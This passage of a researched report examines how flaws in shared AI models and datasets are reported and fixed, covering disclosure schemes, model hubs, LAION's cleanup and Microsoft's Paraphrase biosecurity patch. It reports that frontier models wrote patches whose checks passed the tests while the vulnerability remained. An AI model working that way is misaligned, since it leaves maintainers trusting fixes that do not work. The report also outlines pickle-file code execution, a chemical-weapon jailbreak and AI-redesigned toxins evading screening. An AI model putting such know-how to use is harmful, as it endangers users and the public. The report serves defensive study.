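VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also compares the 217 fixes with 37,966 findings. This comparison makes the record look worse than it is, because most of those findings are candidates that no outside reviewer has checked, and maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) checked the criticism against Anthropic's data and found the criticism only partly justified. The ledger also omits any flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their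 own products.

The number of patches has grown since May, when The Next Web reported only 97. But Anthropic says human review limits the number of reports it can send, so faster review would add to the maintainers' queue. Some reports also waste maintainers' time. VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanner. PHP's security team published 15 CVEs between July and October 2026, and in the same period worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce.

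AI can also write patches, with mixed results so far. Starting in May 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated vulnerabilities for their paper *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. Few patches met the standard for success, which was to close every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program did. The models often closed some routes and missed others, or added checks that passed the tests but left the cause of the vulnerability in place. Stronger models have since come out, but a maintainer still has to decide whether a patch is good enough to release.

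### What carries over to models

This system handles Flaw A well because the maintainer of the loading code can get a CVE number, change the code and publish an advisory. SBOMs, pins and signatures also work for files of weights, since a fingerprint identifies exactly which file a product contains. However, a fine-tuned copy has a different fingerprint, so its SBOM entry must also name the parent model to connect the copy to a warning about the original.

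Flaw B is a worse fit because software fixes are usually smaller and easier to test and merge than changes to weights. A programmer can read a changed line of code and rerun the old attack to see whether it fails. PHP's developers could add their fix to four supported versions of the language and release them all on the same day. Nobody can review a change to millions of weights line by line, and a change that works in the original model may fail in a derivative. Testing a repair of flaw B would give only a new error rate, and someone would have to decide whether it was low enough.

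A PHP developer noticed the first signs of the memory flaw in 2024, but every repair the security team considered had a serious drawback. Some would have broken existing programs or given attackers new ways to crash servers, while others required changes to many extensions that outsiders maintained. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work repeatedly stalled for months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure", and the team is moving towards majority decisions. Trade-offs like these are likely to be normal in repairs to a model's weights.

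Embargoes carry over least well to scientific models. An embargo is meant to keep attackers from learning about a flaw before users have the fix, but flaw B causes harm without an attacker. During an embargo, clinics would keep relying on a model that misses tumours, so they need the warning as soon as someone has confirmed the problem, even if new weights are months away. A dangerous capability is a reason for secrecy, but the secrecy would have no obvious end date because old copies of the model will still exist after any repair.

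## Who is told about a flaw in a model, and who passes it on?

A radiologist who notices that a scanner keeps missing tumours will probably complain to the manufacturer, the only company named on the machine. The manufacturer may not realise that the errors come from a model it downloaded, and the university that published the model may not know that the scanner exists. If this were an ordinary software flaw, both could learn of it from a public advisory with a CVE number. Longpre and colleagues surveyed the reporting systems for AI and consider them decades behind those for software.

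### Why software channels fit models badly

People expect a model to make some mistakes, so one bad result is little evidence of a flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter, whose maker would gain little from a report of one misjudged email but a lot from a report of a simple way to get any email past the filter.

Suppose the tumour model's documented detection rate is 90%, and a clinic reports ten tumours that it missed. If the clinic's patients had 100 tumours in that period, ten misses match the documented rate. If they had only 20, the model missed half, and a model that really finds 90% would do that badly less than once in 100,000 times. The report is therefore useful only if the clinic counted all the tumours, including those the model found. Someone reporting flaw A needs no such count, because a single file that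 runs hostile code is enough to prove the flaw exists.

Whether a behaviour is a flaw also depends on the model's intended use. If the university had said that the model was unsuitable for images from one type of machine, its poor results on those images would be a known limitation, and the manufacturer would have been wrong to use it for them. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's Llama 2, which had a detailed model card, with a Mistral model that had a sparse one. Mistral meant others to fine-tune its model and build it into larger systems, so many complaints that would be valid against a finished product did not apply to it.

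The CVE system defines a vulnerability in any product as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Flaw B does not meet this definition because it needs no attacker. Even flaws that let an attacker fool a model do not always get a CVE number. Cattell and colleagues found only two CVE entries for machine-learning systems. When a security firm found a way round Cylance's malware detector, the problem received no CVE number, although the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which coordinates reports between finders and vendors, published a note about it.

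A flaw can also affect several developers who share no code. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a weakness in one general-purpose model is often present in others. Log4j's maintainers could repair it for everyone, but rival models have no common maintainer. The finder has to tell each company separately, since Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to their competitors.

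People who make derivatives, such as forks, are even harder to reach. They may be known only by a username on a model hub and may have stopped reading messages years ago. The people in charge of the original may also hear of a flaw indirectly, as the maintainers of the LAION image dataset did when they learned of a serious one from the press.

### Who decides whether something is a flaw

Cattell and colleagues propose a process called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. It starts with a fuller model card, written before anyone finds a problem. The card states the model's intent (its purpose and how well it should perform) and its scope (the uses it covers and the known problems that its maker does not expect to fix within a year). One of their examples is a malware detector that should wrongly flag no more than 0.1% of harmless files and miss no more than 10% of malicious ones. They define a flaw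 as any unexpected behaviour outside the stated intent and scope.

Someone who finds a flaw submits sample inputs, the outputs the model should not have produced, and an explanation of how those outputs contradict the model card. The vendor checks whether the samples support the report and whether the behaviour contradicts the card. It can reject the report because the evidence is faulty, the problem is out of scope, or the samples are unrepresentative.

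The finder can appeal any rejection to an independent panel. This matters most when only the vendor has enough data to check the claim. The panel can ask to see those data in confidence, so in the tumour case the university could answer an unfair report without publishing patients' scans. If the data do not refute the report, the panel can recognise the flaw over the vendor's objection. In ordinary software disclosure, a finder whose report the vendor rejects can usually only publish it and hope for public pressure. Commercial platforms for bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) already hear appeals, as does the CVE Program. But Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that taking the final decision away from the vendor departs significantly from how vendors handle CVEs today.

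A vendor could try to avoid complaints by writing a narrow card, so the proposal's "common use" clause requires the card to cover any use that becomes widespread, even if the maker did not plan for it. The threshold could be a share of users or a number of deployments. Such a threshold could work for a company that runs its own model, but the university cannot count the users of a model that people download and copy.

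Another part of the proposal would suit derivatives better. After accepting a report, the vendor keeps the samples and tests each new version on them, in case the flaw returns. The makers of the 40 derivatives could run the same test on their own copies. But for flaw B, the samples are patients' scans, so the hospital might have to run the test for the makers.

Organisers tested the approach at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024. They gave participants a detailed model card and a platform for submitting statistically valid reports, and an independent panel settled disputes. Hundreds of people took part, so the process can work when someone has written a good card and is ready to respond to reports. Many models on Hugging Face have no card, so a panel would often have nothing to judge a report against, and it could not patch the model either.

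### One report for many recipients

In 2025, 34 authors called for a Disclosure Coordination Center to get valid reports to everyone who needs them. According to Longpre and Appel's summary of the proposal, the centre would receive reports in a standard format and send them to data providers, developers, model hubs, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay, which the centre would set for sensitive flaws. Reports about a model's outputs should include how often the bad output appears, which would address the statistical objection to the clinic's ten missed tumours.

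The authors also asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith, because terms of service often forbid the methods that testing requires. Such a promise matters less for a model that anyone can download and test on their own computer. It is more important to include data providers among the recipients, since only the hospital can correct the labels behind flaw B. The authors concede, however, that it is difficult to list everyone who has built a model into a product.

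FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an attempt to build part of this system. Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and databases of AI incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports, while nine offered a route to public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The number of questions ranged from seven on one OpenAI form to 53 on a form from MITRE, a US non-profit that runs the CVE Program.

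Four of the 12 systems accepted reports only about the products of the company that ran them, so they would not take a report about the tumour model. The other eight covered any AI system but differed in which problems they would consider. The CERT Coordination Center's form was for vulnerabilities and CISA's was for security incidents, so neither was an obvious place to report mislabelled scans.

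Longpre and colleagues then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem and judge its urgency. FLARE-AI tries to satisfy both with up to 30 questions, of which only six are compulsory:

- an identifier for the reporter, although contact details are optional
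- the AI system concerned
- the type of flaw
- a description
- the kinds of impact
- the date and time

Two early questions on the form are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it deliberately. A clinic reporting flaw B would answer yes to the first and no to the second, and could skip the questions about attackers.

FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. It suggests recipients, including developers, security coordinators and incident databases, based on the model and the type of problem. The reporter chooses among them, and the system sends the same report to each chosen recipient by email or through a direct connection between computers. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy, so it has no central store of unrepaired flaws for attackers to steal. This also means it cannot follow up a report that nobody answers.

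When FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026, most of its delivery system was not working. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the public version as a demonstration that delivered reports to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it produced a list of recipients and a file that the person reporting the flaw could download.

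One place to report a flaw is the CERT Coordination Center. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that staff review reports and, where they see good reason, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. They can also issue CVE numbers. For a shared model, this coordination is the most useful part of the system because staff can look for other affected products the reporter doesn't know about.

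A month after FLARE-AI launched, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, still described it as an early-stage project that depended on AI companies choosing to take part. They want an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The clearinghouse would grade reports by a common standard and alert all affected companies and relevant governments at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay a reward from a fund the companies supply, and release figures on how long each company took to fix its models.

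They argue for an outside body largely because of secrecy agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but finders must sign agreements that do not clearly let them warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that assist cyberattacks does let them. Other companies may not respond to reports at all. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence that a jailbreak had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

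The clearinghouse would suit a few large companies that run their own models and can repair them quickly. It is less suited to the tumour project, because the project has no obvious budget for rewards and could not repair the derivatives even with a perfect report.

### Would a report reach the people behind a shared model?

FLARE-AI's form accepts reports about any AI system, but its makers designed it for general-purpose ones such as chatbots. The report recipients they consulted were mainly AI companies and security coordinators. They consulted university researchers as people who find and study flaws, not as maintainers who have to fix them. A report on the tumour model could still go to the CERT Coordination Center or to a model hub, but staff there would have to find the right people to tell.

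| Who needs the report | How it might arrive | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The university that posted the model | A coordinator or the hub writes to it | The model has no steward, so nobody reads the message |
| The hospital that labelled the scans | The university forwards it | The report describes missed tumours, and nobody suspects the labels |
| Makers of the 40 derivatives | The hub looks for models that name this one as their parent | The parent field is empty, or the maker has abandoned the account |
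| The scanner manufacturer | A coordinator contacts it, or it checks its own list of components | The list omits the model or names only the derivative |
| Clinics | The manufacturer writes to its customers | The manufacturer never hears of the flaw |

The university has a reasonable chance of hearing about the flaw if someone still maintains the model. The owner of a fork is much less likely to hear about it. Flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data matter most for a shared scientific model, but Longpre and colleagues leave them to future work.

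*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes another way to route reports, in which organisations subscribe to tags. Meta, for example, could receive every report tagged with the name of its Llama 3.3 model. This could also work for derivatives if their makers subscribed to the parent model's tag. The university would not need a complete list of derivatives, and a manufacturer could receive warnings without revealing which model is in its product. But makers would have to know which models theirs was derived from, and a maker who has lost interest is unlikely to subscribe.

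Open subscriptions would also be risky for flaw A, because an attacker could sign up. The coordinator would have to vet the recipients or wait until a fix was available.

### The Paraphrase Project

Scientists have repaired one AI-related flaw across many organisations without having to find every copy of a model. The flaw was in the software that DNA manufacturers use to check each order for sequences that resemble known hazards, such as toxin genes. In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a bioscientist at the company, were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They found that openly available AI tools could redesign the toxin ricin so that its sequence looked unfamiliar but its predicted structure was largely unchanged.

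Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the team approached the leaders of two DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to test thousands of these redesigned sequences. The companies' screening software missed them. The experiment took place entirely on computers, so it did not show that the redesigned proteins would be toxic.

Horvitz and Wittmann told a few trusted contacts, including officials at the White House science office, and put together a team to find a solution. The team included the two DNA suppliers, makers of screening software such as RTX BBN Technologies, a researcher at the University of Birmingham, and the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). Horvitz also consulted Microsoft's security staff, and the team modelled its work on that of a computer emergency response team, which handles serious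 software vulnerabilities.

The team reasoned that it could safely tell anyone with the skills and tools to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because such a person was already close to the problem. This test is stricter than the one for the PHP embargo, which included vendors because they needed time to prepare the fix.

In a Microsoft podcast, Wittmann says that all the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. But the early work dealt only with ricin, and a tool updated to recognise redesigned ricin might still miss other proteins. The team therefore extended the test to 72 proteins (62 toxins and ten viral proteins) and used AI to generate tens of thousands of variants.

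There were too many variants to make and test in a laboratory, so the team used predicted structures to estimate which ones were most likely to work like the originals. These variants matter most, because a redesigned toxin that no longer works is not much of a threat. The unpatched tools differed widely in how many of these variants they flagged, and some flagged hardly any. The patched tools flagged more. But the team's ranking of the variants is uncertain, because a protein can have the right predicted shape and still not work.

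In about July 2024, the team disclosed the flaw to the wider industry through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries. It also shared details of the patch and where to get the updated software. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who chairs the consortium, was a member of the team. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* puts the time taken to develop and distribute the patch at ten months. The account of its success comes mainly from people who took part. The patch protects only orders placed with suppliers that use the updated screening software.

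The team patched the screening software but did not change the design models. Anyone could still download those models, whose abilities also help scientists design medicines. Wittmann argues that safeguards should apply more to the whole system than to individual models, because a tool good at designing useful proteins can also design harmful ones. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS adds that a biological design cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it, so the DNA supplier has a chance to stop it.

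The tumour model has no equivalent of the DNA supplier. The scanner manufacturer could check images before its own copy of the model processes them, but that would not protect patients whose clinics use another derivative. The Paraphrase team could also work with a few software makers and suppliers that it knew by name, and the industry already had a biosecurity consortium. The makers of the 40 derivatives have no such group.

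### What the patch missed, and who may see the details

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested the patched software again on shorter pieces of redesigned DNA, which give a screener less information. Two of the four tools did well without further changes. The third missed too many hazardous pieces and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. On some of the shortest pieces, the four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 means every label is correct and 0 is no better than guessing.

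The screening tools still look for resemblance to known hazards, so they would miss a protein that worked like a toxin but looked almost nothing like one. Current design tools seem largely unable to make such proteins. A laboratory study with harmless proteins also suggested that the design tools it tested could not reliably produce proteins that both kept their function and escaped the patched software. Wittmann and colleagues nevertheless expect the patch to become less effective as design tools improve. Screening tools that predict what a sequence does would be a more lasting solution, but none was ready for everyday use in July 2026. Diggans would like someone to repeat the original study every six months.

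Publishing the work was also risky, because evidence that the screening had failed could help someone evade it. Peer reviewers at *Science* wanted some of the sensitive details the team had left out. Some outside experts favoured full openness so that people could check the results and build better defences, while others wanted to restrict anything that might help an attacker.

As a compromise, the team published its general findings and divided the sensitive material into three tiers. One contains the redesigned protein sequences, another adds the results of screening each sequence, and the last contains the computer code. Researchers apply to IBBIS for access by giving their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and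 lets them respond.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes provisions for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous and for handing the work to another trusted organisation if IBBIS cannot continue. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews indefinitely. Few shared models have a steward with permanent funding, let alone a named successor. *Science* accepted the arrangement and published the paper in October 2025. Wittmann estimated that the team had spent 18 months to two years deciding what to publish and how.

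## What do model hubs do about a flagged model?

The makers of the 40 derivatives have no industry body to warn them, but many probably use the same model hub as the university. The company that runs the hub can therefore act on the original and on many derivatives without first finding each maker. However, most of its tools work only if the person who uploaded the model uses them.

### What Hugging Face can do

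Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository, which also stores a history of changes. The table shows how the main tools apply to the tumour model.

| Tool | Who uses it | Effect in the tumour case |
|---|---|---|
| File scan | The hub, on every upload | May catch flaw A, but not flaw B |
| Warning on the model's page | The owner | Reaches people who visit the page |
| Parent field | The maker of each derivative | Lets the university find derivatives that name its model |
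| Link to a newer version | The owner | Directs visitors to the repaired model |
| Gated access | The owner | Makes people ask before downloading |
| Private or disabled repository | The owner or the hub | Stops new downloads from that page |
| Old revisions | Kept automatically | Leave the flawed file available after a repair |

The closest thing to a recall notice is a link to a newer version. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that when the owner enters the new model's name in a field, the old model's page displays the link. If the new model also has a successor, the link leads to the latest version. In at least one case (*Point to newer version*), a Hugging Face employee, victor, prepared this link for someone else's model but left the owner to accept it.

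Hugging Face lets the owner of a gated model download a list of the names and email addresses of everyone who has requested access. If the university had gated the tumour model from the start, it could write to all of them about flaw B. Gating the model after discovering the flaw would not reveal who had downloaded it earlier, and even a list kept from the start would not include people who got a derivative from another page.

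Owners can also make a repository private. Other people then get a "not found" error and can no longer copy the files, according to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*. A program that tries to download the model would fail, which might alert its developer to a problem but wouldn't explain it. A program with a saved copy would keep working. Some owners remove a model entirely, as Runway did with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5.

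A model can be harder to delete if it has a DOI, a permanent identifier that lets scientific papers cite it. In the forum thread *Locked by DOI model*, the user tomson104 had assigned a DOI by accident and then could not delete the model from the site. Someone replied that the user should email Hugging Face.

When users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face can show it less prominently, ask the owner to gate it or make it private, or disable access, according to the company's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*. The company also bans malicious code, and users who break its content policy can lose their accounts and access to everything they host on the site, according to ConductAtlas' analysis of the policy in *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*. That penalty suits an attacker better than a university whose model is flawed because a partner mislabelled some scans.

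Anyone can report a repository as an ethical issue, a legal issue, not working, or "other". Hugging Face's *Moderation* says that a report opens a public discussion. That suits flaw B, but someone who finds flaw A should first contact the owner privately.

None of these tools notifies everyone who has downloaded a model, and none changes copies outside the hub. People can download an ordinary public model without an account, so the company often has no contact details for them.

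PyTorch Hub, which serves users of the machine-learning library PyTorch, has even less control because it does not store the models. Developers keep them on GitHub, and a single command downloads a repository and runs its loading code. The PyTorch team could drop a dangerous model from its official list, but the command also works with unlisted repositories, and only GitHub or the owner could take the files down. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared PyTorch Hub with Hugging Face and three other hubs, and found documented security scanning only at Hugging Face.

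### Why loading a model can run code

Much of that scanning is for pickle files, which can call existing functions as they load. A pickle file cannot contain a new function, but Hugging Face demonstrates how an attacker can get around this with `exec`, a built-in Python function that runs text as code. The attacker's file imports `exec` and calls it on the text of a malicious program. The file can then load the expected data as usual, so the user may notice nothing wrong.

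Hugging Face's scanner reads these instructions without running them. It lists the functions the file would import and highlights any that look suspicious. Users can add a stricter check to their own programs. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a tool that allows only imports from an approved list.

The Safetensors format needs no such instructions. Each file begins with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The weights follow, and the loading program just reads them into memory. Hugging Face presents the format as a secure alternative to pickle and reports that the security firm Trail of Bits has audited it.

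A Safetensors file contains a model's weights but not the code that uses them. That code usually comes from an established library, but some models need code from their own repository. Users who allow this code to run are trusting the uploader again, even if the weights are in the safer format.

### Can users rely on a "Safe" label?

Digregorio and colleagues examined the hubs and five machine-learning frameworks, which are software libraries for building and loading models. Most dealt with the security risks only partially, often by shifting responsibility to someone else. PyTorch, for example, can restrict a file to weights, but users must then get the model's code separately and decide whether to trust it. Skops, a model-sharing format from the scikit-learn library, has users approve unfamiliar object types before loading them.

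The researchers found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in Skops and the Keras framework. Each could let a model file run an attacker's code, even though both systems had features meant to make loading safer. In one case, Keras silently ignored its "safe mode" setting when loading an older file format. Google's security team declined to fix this and said it no longer treated safe mode as a security boundary. It referred the researchers to the Keras developers, who accepted the report and released a fix.

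Several weeks after the six flaws became public, the team then uploaded working attacks for all of them to Hugging Face, with the company's permission. Hugging Face runs several scanners and displays the most severe result. It labelled three of the attacks "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and the scan of the sixth never finished. The two "Safe" files were in the Skops format, which Hugging Face had introduced but none of its scanners could check.

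The scanners also raised false alarms. Keras models can include custom operations called Lambda layers, and Hugging Face labelled models "Unsafe" even when their Lambda layers were harmless. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* acknowledges that code inside weights is not always malicious. The company may have improved its scanners since the test.

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with security scanners. The sample was small and partly recruited through social media, but the result suggests that an incorrect "Safe" label could make users less careful. A label such as "format not supported" would have been more accurate for the Skops files.

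### How widely people use flagged models

Developers can miss even an accurate warning if they never visit the model's page. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) of Adelaide University studied how people used 16,977 Hugging Face models after the security firm Protect AI had flagged them. They took the list from the firm's database as it stood in January 2026, searched GitHub for each model's exact name, and used Hugging Face's records to find derivatives and hosted apps.

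| Where flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories |
| Derivatives on Hugging Face | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives, 43 of them also flagged |
| Apps hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

Four models accounted for about half of the 419 derivatives. The image-recognition model YOLO11 had 100, BARTBana_v5 had 50, medalpaca-7b (a language model for medical questions) had 32, and lxyuan/distilbert-student had 24. A hub with limited staff could therefore start by contacting the people behind a few large families.

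Protect AI flagged the distilbert-student model, which classifies text as positive or negative, because its pickle file could run code when loaded. People had downloaded the model more than 655,000 times. The researchers found it in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 hosted apps. Five of the repositories also distributed it inside container images, which are ready-to-run software packages. Someone who installs one of these images may never see the warning on the model's page.

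Only four of the 24 derivatives had moved to Safetensors. The other 20 still used the older file format, and converting the original file would not change them. The hub had not scanned most of the 24, and several had triggered warnings about pickle imports.

A repair to the original could reach some programs automatically, though. Many programs download a model by name and would get the new file at their next download. Programs that use a saved copy or have pinned the old revision would not get it. Hugging Face recommends pinning a revision for security.

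Nguyen and colleagues also studied how developers loaded flagged models in 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories. None of the recurring patterns in the code included a check of the model's origin or digital fingerprint. In a closer analysis, they found 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to that model's vulnerability. The conditions for the vulnerability were present in 553 of them.

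Most of these cases involved unsafe file loading. In 272 cases, the loading function offered no safeguard, and in 261, the developer had left out an available safeguard or switched it off. Leaving it out is not always dangerous, because PyTorch has restricted what its loading function accepts by default since version 2.6.

For ordinary software, tools check a project's components against public advisories and alert the developer. Nguyen and colleagues found no equivalent that warns a developer when a program loads a flagged model. They suggest adding a warning or approval step to shared download functions, including Hugging Face's. Several frameworks rely on these functions, so one change could reach many developers who never look at the model's page.

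### What the Adelaide figures do not show

A flag does not prove an attack, and the study did not run the programs it found. A model's name may appear in code that nobody uses. The most referenced model was a tiny test file from Hugging Face, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, mainly for automated tests. Including such files makes the total look more alarming than it is.

However, the searches missed programs that assemble a model's name while running, and did not cover private code. The 419 derivatives include only those whose makers named a parent model. The count of 43 flagged derivatives is also hard to interpret, because an unflagged derivative may be safe or may not have been scanned.

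The scanners check for hostile code and hidden changes to a model's structure. They don't check for mislabelled training data, so the study provides little evidence about how often flaws like flaw B spread through a family of models.

### What happened when researchers reported unsafe apps

A hub has more control over apps that run on its own computers. These apps, which Hugging Face calls Spaces, let people use a model through a web page. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) examined 972,546 public apps on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope. They found 27 with apparent backdoors, some more than a year old. In one case, a user had copied someone else's app, including code that let an attacker run commands on it.

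Gu and colleagues reported the 27 apps to the platforms, which had the power to stop them but had removed only eight by the time of publication. Some of the others were suspicious but unconfirmed because their developers had disguised the code.

Most of the other problems were for the apps' owners to fix, and contacting them took considerable work, including 643 emails. The researchers used dedicated security channels at companies such as Microsoft and IBM, and emailed owners who listed an address. Where they found no address, they asked for one in the app's public forum and sent the details only after the owner replied. This keeps the details private, but it fails if nobody reads the forum.

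Hugging Face fixed several flaws in its own platform and paid Gu and colleagues $2,369 in rewards. Other platform flaws were still open, so the researchers left them out of their messages to app owners. Someone who reports a flaw may therefore have to coordinate with the hub and the app owner separately and tell them different things.

Old components were a much larger problem than backdoors. 139,475 apps, or 14.3%, used versions of the app-building software Gradio with a known vulnerability that could let an attacker run code. The count is based on version numbers, so some of these apps may not have been open to attack. A hub could stop the apps or require an update, but either could disrupt services people rely on.

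Platforms can prevent some problems through their design. ModelScope makes developers start from its official base images, which contain the basic software an app needs, while Hugging Face lets them use any image. ModelScope's rule limits developers but blocks one route for hostile software.

### When the fault is scientific

Hugging Face could help with flaw B but could not confirm it, because the company does not have the patients' scans or the records showing who had cancer. Its security scanners could pass every file while the model continued to miss tumours on one type of machine. The model card might show that the university had never tested the model on that machine, but it would not show how many tumours the model missed or why.

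If a clinic reported the problem and the university disagreed, the hub would have to decide what to do based on incomplete evidence. Removing the model could protect some patients but could also stop new users from getting a model that works well on other machines. Leaving it up without comment could expose more patients to a known risk. A notice describing the dispute would be a reasonable interim step if it named the affected machine and linked to the evidence.

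The hub could also send that notice to the owners of every derivative that lists the tumour model as its parent. Those owners already have accounts on the hub, and it could notify them without deciding who was right. The main argument for giving hubs some responsibility is that they can reach people the university may not know. The hospital and the clinics would still have to establish whether the model was missing tumours, and someone else would have to warn the scanner manufacturer if it had downloaded the model without an account.

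## What happened when shared datasets were found unsafe?

Repairing flaw B starts with correcting the hospital's labels, because retraining on the same mislabelled scans would reproduce the fault. If the hospital had also published those scans for other researchers, strangers would have copies of the data, datasets derived from it and models trained on it. The hospital would then be in much the same position as the university. Several maintainers of public datasets have faced this problem since 2019.

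### How LAION cleaned its dataset

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.8 billion links to pictures on the public web, each paired with a short text. The non-profit LAION assembled it in 2022 for research. It doesn't include the pictures themselves, so anyone training a model on it has to download them from the links. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular series of image generators, used parts of it.

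In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel compared the dataset with digital fingerprints of known illegal images and used similarity searches and automatic classifiers to find further candidates, which outside organisations then verified. The report counted 1,008 links to confirmed or likely abuse images.

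LAION (2024) says it learned of the problem from Bloomberg one day before the report came out, although Stanford had known for weeks or even months. LAION argues that Stanford should have told it first, as in coordinated disclosure. The complaint is reasonable, since LAION took the dataset down as soon as it knew and could have done so weeks earlier. But earlier notice would not have cleaned the copies other people already had. LAION posted a message on its website asking those users to delete the dataset or remove the suspect links themselves.

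LAION then had to find the illegal links without looking at the pictures, so it used hashes, digital fingerprints that let a computer recognise a known file. It had already computed hashes for the pictures in its dataset in March 2023 to protect against attackers who replace the picture behind a link. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse material, and Thiel supplied some more. Between February and April 2024, LAION compared these hashes with its own and found 2,236 matching links, including all 1,008 from the Stanford report.

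LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links probably no longer work, but that limit applies only to material on the lists LAION received. The comparison would miss any image that the child-protection organisations had not yet catalogued. It would also miss altered copies, because resizing a picture changes this kind of hash.

LAION could not publish the 2,236 links, since the list would serve as a directory of illegal material. Removing only those links from the dataset would have had almost the same effect, because anyone with the old version could have compared the two. LAION therefore also removed many more links whose pictures an automatic filter rated as very likely unsafe and whose text contained suspicious words. The main new version omits about 65 million links, of which only about one in 29,000 matched a hash of suspected abuse material.

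LAION released a new list, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, eight months after it took LAION-5B down. People with an old copy can clean it by deleting every entry that does not appear in the new list. They do not have to download the whole dataset again, and they never learn which of the deleted links were illegal. The same comparison works on datasets that others derived from LAION-5B. LAION urged laboratories to switch to the new list but could not make them do so.

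The hospital could use this method more easily. A list of scan numbers and corrected labels would not help a criminal, so the list would need no decoys. Anyone with a copy of the scans could apply the corrections in minutes, though retraining the models would take longer.

### What happened to the models trained on LAION-5B

When the cleaned dataset came out, Thiel praised the improvement but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce child abuse imagery. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that one such model was an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had identified as the most popular model for generating explicit images.

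It is hard to say how much the illegal pictures contributed to this ability. The 1,008 links were about one in 5.8 million, and a model might also combine what it learned from pornography with what it learned from ordinary photographs of children. Retraining on a list that lacks only the known abuse images might therefore solve only part of the problem. LAION also published a stricter version without most of the pornography, and retraining on that would be better.

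The company Runway had been distributing the model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, on Hugging Face. It removed the page on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION's release and eight months after the Stanford report. A few days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still public. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". A developer who read this would conclude that the model was old and see no reason to check products that contained it.

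Other users soon uploaded copies of the model. One user's page, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, has a notice at the top explaining that it is a mirror of Runway's deprecated model and has no connection with the company. Another user posted an "archival re-upload" titled *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, with a warning that the model dates from 2022 and is several generations behind. Both copies were still online in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face can disable them, but Runway's explanation gave it no safety reason to do so.

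### The autism photographs

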